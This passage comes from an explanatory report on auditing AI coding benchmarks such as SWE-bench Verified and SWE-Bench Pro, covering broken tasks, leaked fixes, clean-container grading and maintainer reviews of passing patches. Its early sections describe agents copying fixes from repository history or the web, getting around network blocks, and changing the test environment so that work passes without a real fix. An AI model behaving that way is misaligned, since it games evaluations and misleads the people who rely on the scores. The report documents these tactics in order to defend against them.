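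Open access can also change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored about three points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but more than four points lower with restricted access.

Rates of retrieval vary too widely for a standard correction. NIST found that the agent succeeded by looking up the solution in 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, but calls this a lower bound. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5.0% of its SWE-Bench Pro V2 runs with the network open. The models, tasks and instructions differed between these studies, and Jain found that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased the number of attempts at retrieval. The problem also extends beyond bug fixing. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a game-programming benchmark, agents solved more of the tasks taken from existing repositories when the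 network was open.

### Removing access to the answer

An agent may find the fix in the history stored with the repository. Each task runs from an image, which is a saved copy of the repository and the software it needs, and some images include changes that developers made after the issue. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that this later history raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the affected models.

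Epoch AI deletes all Git history after the date of the issue. Jain replaced the whole history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their images, but Jain's copies predated that fix, so an auditor should inspect the images that an evaluation used.

Evaluators restrict agents' network access to different degrees. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a methods page from the Center for AI Safety, describes blocking GitHub's addresses and acknowledges that stronger models may get around its safeguards. A list of blocked sites works only if it includes every site with a copy of the fix. Jain instead allowed only approved sites that distribute software packages, and called this a best-effort control.

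While the agent runs, Dan and colleagues block every network connection except the one to its language model. They also turn off web tools that run outside the container, because restricting the container's network would not affect them. The network is open before the agent starts and during grading because 32 tasks need to download something.

Restricting the network can also remove legitimate help. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some issues link to web pages or images that contain part of the problem description. An agent that cannot open them may fail for lack of information, which may account for part of any drop in score. The study blocks web retrieval anyway because its researchers consider leakage the greater risk. It also forbids agents to inspect the repository's history. If an agent's software cannot enforce that rule, the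 researchers search the log afterward and count a pass as a failure if the agent broke it. This can penalize an agent that looked at the history for an ordinary reason and found nothing useful, which is a good reason to remove the later history beforehand.

Reading the logs is still useful after these steps because it can show whether the restrictions worked. NIST gives its AI reviewers the reference solutions so they can recognize a copied one. It also recommends that evaluators publish their logs.

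### Grading the patch in a clean container

Even with access blocked, an agent can still change the environment in which the tests run. Dan and colleagues started from a harness that ran the hidden tests in the same container where the agent had worked, so changes outside the submitted patch could affect the grade. They showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code.

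Their revised protocol saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the task's image, and runs the tests there. Changes outside the patch are discarded. Dan and colleagues found several runs, by three models, that depended on such changes, passing in the agent's container but failing in the clean one.

Clean grading does not catch improper changes inside the patch itself, so Dan and colleagues also search patches for suspicious additions, such as large new directories that imitate an outside library. It does not catch copied fixes either, so it must be combined with limits on access to the repository's history and the network. Even the full protocol does not address memorization, and the public fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are older than the models they tested.

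## Finding tasks that reject correct solutions

Auditors usually look for false failures, the correct patches that hidden tests reject, by starting from failed runs:

1. Choose the tasks that strong agents keep failing. If the tests reject most correct patches, even a very capable agent will rarely pass. One failed run means little, but dozens of failures on the same task are a reason to look.
2. Compare the instruction with the hidden tests. For every function name, message, value and behavior that a test checks, find the place in the instruction or the existing code where an agent could have learned it.
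3. Read the failed patches and the test output. Hard tasks have low pass rates too, and the patches show which kind of task this is. If several agents did what the instruction asks and all failed on the same assertion, the assertion is probably at fault.
4. Have several engineers judge each task independently, and look again where they disagree.

### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

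OpenAI's two audits in 2026 both worked roughly this way. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI began the first audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

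The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% (49 tasks), the tests enforced implementation details that the description does not require. In 18.8% (26 tasks), they checked for extra behavior that the description does not mention. Another 5.1% (7 tasks) had other problems. OpenAI first called the two main categories "narrow" and "wide" tests, then renamed them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The new name for the second category attributes the defect to the description instead of the tests, but it refers to the same mismatch between them.

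The pylint task mentioned earlier, `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, is OpenAI's example of an overly strict test. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a Python program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what type a value should have. For example, the user wanted a parameter `a` with the hint `str` to appear in the diagram as something like `a : String`.

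An agent could add this in many ways. Pylint's developers put part of the code in a new function, `get_annotation`, and one of their test files imports that function by name. If an agent's patch doesn't define a function with that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so the patch fails however good its diagrams are.

OpenAI's example of an underspecified prompt is `sympy__sympy-18199`. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x that satisfy

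xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a evenly, x = 0 is always a solution, because both remainders are zero. The function missed this solution. For `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, for example, it did not return 0. The issue reports only this bug, and an agent can fix it by checking whether p divides a and adding 0 to the results.

The developers' pull request resolved three issues with `nthroot_mod`. It also made the function work when p is not a prime number, which takes much more mathematics. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

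Both tasks had passed OpenAI's 2024 review. Comparing pylint's test file with the issue shows that the test imports a name the issue never mentions, yet all three developers who reviewed the task let it through. The problem was easier for the 2026 reviewers to spot because the log of a failed run shows the import error.

### What the 59.4% refers to

The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, so if the reviewers' judgments are right, at least 16% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are defective. The rate for the whole set is probably below 59.4%, because OpenAI picked the 138 audited tasks for being hard to pass. The audit did not cover the other 362. Some of them may have defects too, but probably fewer of this kind, since o3 would be unlikely to keep passing a task whose tests reject most correct patches unless it had memorized the fix.

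Models can sometimes pass a defective task. One of Anthropic's models later scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves about 30 failures, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 tasks. A model can guess a function name or remember it from training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with Django's `edit_only` parameter.

An earlier audit, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), produced a lower estimate. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard at the time had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 to be invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid, or 10% if it also holds for the tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved. They concluded that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were invalid.

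Brand and Denain deliberately set a low bar for calling a task invalid. They counted one task as invalid because the issue described a failure with negative hours but the tests also checked negative minutes, although many engineers would expect a fix for hours to cover minutes. OpenAI's estimate is still higher, probably in part because at least six people read each of its tasks and any of them could raise a problem.

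### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI next audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked each task's instruction, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two separate ways.

In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task inside its repository. The agents could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.

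In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference patch before seeing the filter's analysis or any agent's log. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8. It did not recommend another benchmark in its place, and instead asked for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models. (The "Scale" in the headline is Scale AI, the company that developed SWE-Bench Pro.)

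OpenAI sorted the defects into four categories. The first two, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are the same as before, except that a missing requirement now counts only if an agent could not reasonably infer it. The third is misleading prompts, which point the agent toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. The fourth is weak tests, which OpenAI calls "low-coverage tests".

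The 30% therefore combines defects that lower scores with defects that raise them. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem. The agent review put 4.1%, or about 30 tasks, in that category. Subtracting these leaves about 180 of the engineers' 249 tasks and 170 of the agents' 200, or 23% to 25% of the benchmark. These counts are approximate because a task could have several labels, but they suggest that the two reviews found nearly the same number of tasks that reject correct work, and that most of the difference between their totals comes from weak tests.

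The best score on SWE-Bench Pro also shows that agents can pass many broken tasks. The model that scored 80.3% failed 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 on the engineers' list. Weak tests could explain up to 69 of these passes. The rest probably came from lucky guesses, memory or copied solutions.

### Why the agents and the engineers disagreed

The agents investigated every task with the repository open, so they could clear up some apparent ambiguities by reading nearby code. The engineers began with only the task statement, the tests and the reference patch. The engineers were more likely to give a task several labels, and OpenAI concluded that the agent review undercounted tasks with additional or overlapping problems.

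Weak tests may also be harder to notice than overly strict ones. When an overly strict test rejects a correct patch, a reviewer can examine the patch and the error message from the failed run. To spot a weak test, the reviewer has to think of a wrong patch that would pass.

OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with 74% of the categories the agents had assigned. The Decoder describes this as the two sides agreeing in 74% of cases, but the figure measures overlap on the type of defect, not on whether a task is broken. On that second question the overlap was higher. Both lists came from the same 286 tasks, so they must share at least 163 tasks, or over 80% of the agents' list.

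### What an audit of flagged tasks can miss

OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the audit cannot show how many broken tasks the filter missed. An auditor could estimate this by mixing some randomly chosen unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers found defects in 5 of 50 unflagged tasks, the other 395 would probably contain about 40 more. Mixing the tasks would also reduce bias, since reviewers who know that every task is under suspicion may be too ready to find fault.

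An audit that selects tasks because models failed them is especially likely to miss two kinds of defect. Tasks with weak tests are easy to pass, so they are rarely selected. Overly strict tests can also be missed if models have memorized the exact names the tests require.

Two independent audits of SWE-Bench Pro did not start from failures. In one, the auditor used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that weak tests were the most common problem. In OpenAI's audit, weak tests were a minority of the defects. We would expect this difference if starting from failures hides weak tests.

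The random sample also included a task whose tests require a bug. Flipt, the program for switching features on and off, has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. Its developers mistakenly made it behave like the opposite operator, and the benchmark took its tests from a version before they fixed this. One test applies the operator to the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. It requires "false" even though 3 is not in the list, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

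The other auditor examined the entire public set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, because the issue or the code was ambiguous or because the tests were too narrow, such as those that required exact class names. The upper end of that range is close to OpenAI's figures, which fall to 23% to 25% when weak tests are excluded. But "unsolvable" is a stricter standard than "broken", so the agreement may be partly luck.

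### Counting rejected patches instead of broken tasks

Datacurve, whose DeepSWE benchmark competes with SWE-Bench Pro, measured how often each benchmark's tests grade patches wrongly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. (Datacurve's own summary gives 25% and 8%.) For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

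These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's share of broken tasks, because an overly strict test may reject some correct patches and accept others. But they do make it possible to estimate the effect on a score. Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 80% of the tasks. The tests wrongly reject 24% of those patches, which costs 19.2 points, and wrongly accept 8.5% of the rest, which adds 1.7. The reported score is

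80 − 19.2 + 1.7 = 62.5%.

The 24% may be inaccurate for several reasons. The sample had 900 runs but only 30 tasks, and patches for the same task tend to fail for the same reason. If every task's patches failed or passed together, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. The judge was a language model, which could misread an instruction in the same way as the agent and call a wrong patch correct. Datacurve also had an interest in showing that its own benchmark was better.

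*Auditing DeepSWE*, an independent check, found that 4 of DeepSWE's 113 reference patches fail their own tests. Datacurve could have measured its low error rates accurately and still missed these failures, because a random sample of 30 tasks has a 29% chance of including none of the four.

### Automated task auditors

Paying six engineers to read every task is expensive, so some researchers have built language-model tools to do the same job. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA). It uses Claude Opus 4.7 in a coding agent that reads a task's instruction, tests and reference patch, and cites a file as evidence for each defect it reports.

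ABA's prompt includes a thought experiment in which five competent developers in the field receive the instruction without the tests. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task has a defect, though a clear task is not defective just because it is hard. A defect is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require with deliberate effort, such as consulting documentation or the project's history. It is major if expertise could not make up for the missing information, or if the tests check something other than what the instruction specifies.

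Wang and colleagues ran ABA on both benchmarks in full. The table counts each task once, by its most serious defect.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Major defect | Minor defect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4.2%) | 36 (7.2%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 (11.6%) | 142 (19.4%) |

The audit cost an average of $0.42 per task on SWE-bench Verified, or about $210 for the whole set.

ABA reported major defects in both of OpenAI's examples, the pylint and SymPy tasks, without searching the web or looking at the projects' history. Across all of SWE-bench Verified, though, it found defects of any kind in only 57 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers found them in 82 of just 138. ABA may have missed many defects, or the engineers may have been stricter.

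ABA raises some false alarms and misses some defects. Wang and colleagues checked 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks by hand and found that 73% were fully correct. When ABA also read the logs of agents' runs, 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified were correct. Even with the logs, it found only 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently.

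The logs can also bias the audit, because an auditor that knows an agent failed may look for a reason to excuse the failure. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the additional findings were concentrated in tasks that agents had failed, and on most of the benchmarks they were not. However, without the logs, ABA rated as major only about half of the defects it had rated as major with them.

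In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a similar tool, BenchGuard, which looks for contradictions between a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment. They tested it on scientific data analysis tasks and left benchmarks like SWE-bench for future work. In one benchmark of 102 tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. In another set of 50 tasks, independent experts had already identified 24 problems. The best single model found 13, and five models together found 20, at a total cost of under $15.

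The expert review also missed things. In one task, the reference program silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models detected this, but the expert review did not record it. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know a solution well stop seeing the choices it contains, so human reviewers should probably read the instruction and decide how they would solve the task before they open the reference patch.

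### Ambiguity that the repository can resolve

Some tasks look ambiguous only to someone who has not read the code. Developers often get vague bug reports and find the missing details in the project, where similar functions may show how to name a parameter or word an error message. Finding these details is part of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. An auditor who removes every task with an incomplete description may therefore make the benchmark easier without making it more accurate.

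The audits partly support this objection. Brand and Denain say their estimate could fall to about 5% if they relied more on each repository's conventions. OpenAI gave its agents access to the repositories for this reason, and the agents judged fewer tasks broken than the engineers did. In ABA's results, minor defects outnumber major ones by about five to three on both benchmarks. If gaps that developers can work out for themselves do not count as defects, ABA's totals fall by more than 60%.

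But reading the code does not help with either of OpenAI's examples. The name `get_annotation` appears nowhere in pylint's old code, because the developers invented it for the fix. An agent might notice that SymPy's function cannot handle non-prime moduli, but the issue does not ask for that feature. Even when the code offers a hint, two developers may follow different conventions and the tests may accept only one, so the result depends partly on luck. ABA's definition of a minor defect covers such tasks, where some competent developers will choose a reasonable interpretation that the tests reject.

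An agent's access to information also affects what it can work out. Under ABA's instructions, the project's history is a legitimate source of information, but some evaluators delete that history or forbid agents to read it, to stop them from copying the fix. If a detail appears only in the history, those agents can't find it, and a minor defect becomes a major one. Auditors should judge each task with the same access that the agents had.

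Auditors can also ask any reviewer who calls a task fair to cite the lines in the instruction or the original code that establish what the tests require. If that information appears only in the reference patch or the tests, the agent did not have a fair chance.

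## Reading passing patches by hand

To find wrong patches that weak tests let through, someone has to read the patches the harness accepted and decide whether each one does what the task asks. This is slow, and readers make mistakes. Auditors who write extra tests or compare programs automatically still need people to decide which differences are errors.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample of an agent's passing patches gives an unbiased estimate of how many are wrong. Picking suspicious-looking patches finds errors faster but overstates how common they are. When an audit covers several agents, one patch from each of 100 tasks is more informative than ten patches from each of ten tasks, because a weak test often lets the same mistake through in every patch for that task.

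Readers should not know who wrote a patch. Mixing in some reference patches helps show how often readers reject correct work, and adding some patches with known errors helps show how often they miss mistakes. A random sample alone may contain too few errors to measure the miss rate. Jarmak gives an example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The auditor leaves the added patches out when estimating the share of passing patches that are wrong.

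### Deciding in advance what counts as wrong

Readers need written definitions of "wrong" and "incomplete" before they start, or they may judge the last patch by a different standard from the first. A patch is wrong if it does not fix the reported problem or breaks something that worked. It is incomplete if it handles the reported case but misses others that the instruction or the surrounding code clearly implies. If the request covers both text and numeric passwords, the Django patches that handle only text ones are incomplete.

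Other patches behave as asked but duplicate code the project already has, lack documentation or ignore its formatting rules. A maintainer would ask for changes because these patches fall short of the project's standards, but they are false passes only if the instruction asked for what they lack. An auditor who counts them together with false passes will get a high number that is hard to interpret.

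Like task reviewers, readers should study the instruction before opening the reference patch. Then they should look for an input on which the agent's patch misbehaves, and run the patch on it. A difference from the reference patch is only a reason to look more closely.

### Two readers and a "cannot tell" label

Some patches can't be clearly judged right or wrong. *Research Update* (2025), from the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, includes a task that asked for a JavaScript function to call a given piece of code once for each element of an array. The agent's function skipped gaps in the array and returned the array, while the reference function didn't skip gaps and returned nothing. The instruction doesn't specify either behavior, and the tests don't check them. A reader forced to choose a verdict would be guessing, so the form needs a "cannot tell" option.

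Two people should label each patch without seeing each other's answers. Before they discuss their labels, the auditor measures how often they agree, then has a third person settle the disagreements.

Raw agreement looks better than it is when most patches are fine. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders judge 100 items. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rejecting 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90%. But each of them accepts 90 items, so two graders who accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the part that chance would produce:

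κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The example is worse than "90% agreement" suggests, because both graders reject only 5 items, while at least one rejects 15. The estimated share of bad items could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If both graders accept everything, they agree completely, but kappa is undefined and the result doesn't show whether they can spot an error.

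### How precise the result is

Suppose the readers have settled their disagreements and judge 30 of 100 patches to be wrong. Another random sample would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true shares that fit the result. For a share p in a sample of n patches, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 100, this is (0.3192 ± 0.0918) / 1.0384, or about 22% to 40%. For an agent with a resolve rate of 80%, false passes would then make up somewhere between 18 and 32 points of the score. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many patches.

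Unclear cases widen the range. If the readers could not decide on another 10 of the 100 patches, the auditor can calculate the interval twice, first counting all 10 as correct and then counting them all as wrong. The full range is then 22% to 50%.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a sample contains no examples of what the auditor is counting, because it gives an interval of zero width however small the sample. METR's 2025 study found that none of 15 patches was ready to merge, and its first chart showed an interval from 0 to 0, which METR corrected a day later. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 15 is 0% to 20%.

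Formulas of this kind don't account for mistakes by the people reading the patches. If they misunderstand what a project considers correct, a larger sample will make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

### SWE-Bench+: 251 patches from one agent

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports an early manual audit of SWE-bench. The team studied SWE-agent with GPT-4, which led the public leaderboard when they began. For each passing patch, three team members independently read the issue and compared the patch with the reference patch. They settled disagreements by discussion but did not publish how often they disagreed.

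| Label | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solution given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Different files or functions changed | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, but different from the reference patch | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more comprehensive than the reference patch | 15 | 6.0% |

The reviewers blamed weak tests for letting through the 78 incorrect, incomplete or misplaced fixes, 31.08% of the passing patches. Another 32.67% had solutions given away in the issue or its comments. The reviewers read every patch with a confirmed pass, so the uncertainty for this agent comes from their judgments rather than from sampling. Counting only incorrect fixes would lower the share blamed on weak tests to 13%, and counting both incorrect and incomplete fixes would lower it to 27%.

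The paper's best-known result is that the resolve rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after the audit. The starting figure is 286 of 2,294 tasks, the number that the agent's results file listed as solved. The final figure is the 91 patches that the readers judged correct, again out of 2,294. The drop of 8.5 points has three sources:

- Weak tests account for 78 patches, or 3.4 points.
- Leaked solutions account for 82 patches, or 3.6 points.
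- The remaining 35 patches, or 1.5 points, had no log confirming that all the tests passed. The researchers left them out of the reading, and the final figure treats them as failures.

Elsewhere the paper gives the corrected rate as 5.49%, which matches 126 patches (the 91 correct ones plus these 35). So the two figures differ because of how unread patches were counted.

Less than half of the drop therefore comes from patches the readers considered wrong. Copied solutions can still be correct patches. Removing only the 78 passes attributed to weak tests would lower the resolve rate from 10.9% of the tasks (251 confirmed passes) to 7.5%.

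Some of the labels are also questionable. Aleithan and colleagues counted a solution in the issue's comments as leaked because they believed that models receive the comments. SWE-bench's usual setup leaves the comments out, so the agent may never have seen some of those solutions. The label "different files or functions changed" is weak evidence of an error, since developers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

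Their example of an incorrect fix is also doubtful. It comes from a Django issue requesting a way to iterate in reverse over an `OrderedSet`, a collection without duplicates that stores its items in a dictionary. They write that the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary, that the agent's patch reverses only the keys, and that the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described should give the same result, which they could have checked by running both on a short list.

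They repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Verified, where the same agent had 112 passing patches. They judged 25 of these (22%) incorrect or incomplete and found leaked solutions for another 37. OpenAI's review had barely looked for weak tests, so it is not surprising that some faulty patches passed.

These percentages can't be used to correct other agents' scores. GPT-4 solved about an eighth of the tasks. A stronger model may write fewer wrong patches for those same tasks, but it will also pass harder ones, where a single test may check less of the required behavior, so its overall share of wrong patches could be higher or lower. The paper's figures also vary between systems. On a new set of 548 recent issues, the readers accepted 4 of 23 passing patches from a simple GPT-4 system that retrieves files and writes a patch. For AutoCodeRover, an agent using GPT-4o, they labeled 21 patches correct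 and 25 suspicious. These counts are approximate because the table's totals for two of the four systems do not match its rows. Of the 78 suspicious patches in the new set, 48 were labeled as changing different files or functions.

### Ten agents compared with the reference patches

Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, covered more agents but read less by hand. They collected 4,892 patches by the ten highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and used software to compare them with the reference patches. Of these, 1,663 had passed. About 73% of the passing patches changed exactly the same files as the reference patch, but only 19% changed exactly the same functions. For individual agents, the share that changed the same functions ranged from 6% to 26%.

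Chen and Jiang conclude that agents often change code that the hidden tests were not written to check, so a patch may pass and still break something. Their figures cover how often agents make such changes, but not how often the changes break something. Some differences from the reference patch are harmless. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference patch's files in only 15% of its passing patches, but it also created about 640 new files across all its patches. Stray files would cause a mismatch even when the fix is right.

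They also ran SonarQube, a program that looks for likely bugs and poor style without running the code, on the files before and after each passing patch. It found no statistically significant increase in bugs for any agent and no security vulnerabilities, including in the reference patches. This is mild reassurance, because SonarQube looks for general patterns and doesn't check whether a patch does what the issue asked for. An auditor with little time could use a comparison like Chen and Jiang's to choose which patches to read first, as long as they don't treat those patches as a random sample.

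### Would the project accept the patch?

Maintainers are responsible for the code they accept, so they care not only whether a patch works but also whether it has tests and documentation and whether other developers can follow it. METR's 2025 study compared this stricter standard with hidden tests on 18 real issues, 15 from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue.

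An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read one patch for each of 15 tasks to judge whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 patches was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses in the code. Only one had a fault in its core functionality; the other three were correct but fell below the project's standards. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

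In one of the three, the agent had to cut a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores as several units. Its function passed all 26 tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the developers' version. But the function included unnecessary checks and didn't use an existing helper function, and the patch lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

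The study is too small to estimate how often passing patches are mergeable. None of the four passing patches was mergeable, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 49% for the true share. The readers were also METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

### The 2026 study with maintainers

METR (2026) ran a larger version with four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub, as usual, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

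METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so part of the rejection rate for the models' patches must reflect differences between reviewers or changes in standards over time. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

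After this correction, the harness's scores were on average 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. Together these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or roughly a third after the correction. According to METR, maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches even after the correction.

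METR's margins of error do not include the uncertainty in the correction. If the maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, the Wilson interval for their acceptance rate is 54% to 80%. Using those limits instead of 68% would put the average gap between about 15 and 29 points. A gap remains at either limit, but its size is much less certain than it appears when reported as 24.2 points.

Dividing by the acceptance rate also assumes that the maintainers would reject a good patch equally often whoever wrote it, and that they never accept a bad one by mistake. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true share of good patches is lower than the adjusted figure. The maintainers might also have recognized some of the human patches, since those are already in their projects. That would make the 68% too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

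For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- The patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little better than 3.7 Sonnet's, although more of its patches failed only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A single rate of "unmergeable" patches would hide these differences, and only the patches with functional faults are evidence of weak tests.

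The study has no measure of agreement between maintainers, because METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's unclear whether its larger gap comes from weaker tests, higher standards or a stricter reviewer. METR also checked whether seeing the same issue several times made the maintainers harsher or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

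The maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. METR uses this to support its assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. But the result does not contradict OpenAI's finding that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests, because the Wilson interval for 1 in 27 is about 1% to 18% and METR did not choose these patches at random.

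### Agents had no chance to respond to review

People rarely get a patch accepted without revising it in response to the maintainer's comments. In its July 2026 post, OpenAI points out that pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The human patches in METR's comparison are the results of that process, while the agents' patches are first drafts, so even the 68% is the wrong baseline for comparing agents with people.

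METR accepts this. It expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the agents were unable to write mergeable code. It concludes that people who read a 60% score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful an agent is without further help.

How much the objection matters depends on why the maintainer rejected the patch. If the code works but ignores a naming convention, one review comment would probably be enough to fix it, so we learn little about the agent by counting the patch as a failure. But if the patch leaves the bug in place, the passing grade is wrong even though the agent might have fixed the bug after a review, because the benchmark recorded a success without one. An auditor checking the tests can therefore disregard the objection for wrong and incomplete patches, but should leave rejections over quality out of the count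 of false passes.

Anyone using the scores to predict agents' usefulness needs a different experiment. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including rounds of review.

### Building mergeability into the grade

Asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance, as *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short description and the project's rules for testing and style, which partly answers the complaint that agents aren't told the standards they must meet. It still gets no feedback from a reviewer.

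Each task has a list of criteria, and the maintainer marks some of them as blockers, meaning faults that would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Hidden tests check the behavior, but other checks cover things that SWE-bench ignores:

- The harness runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
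- It checks whether the patch changes files it should leave alone or is larger than the maintainer allows.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability against written instructions.
- On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the agent's function names and wording, so that a good solution does not fail over a name.

The task's author checks for weak criteria by writing a deliberately incorrect or incomplete solution and trying to get it to pass, and for overly strict criteria by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. Both checks are useful for any benchmark. Lu and colleagues also report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it once as a lower rate of false passes and elsewhere as fewer grading errors of both kinds, so the figure is hard to use.

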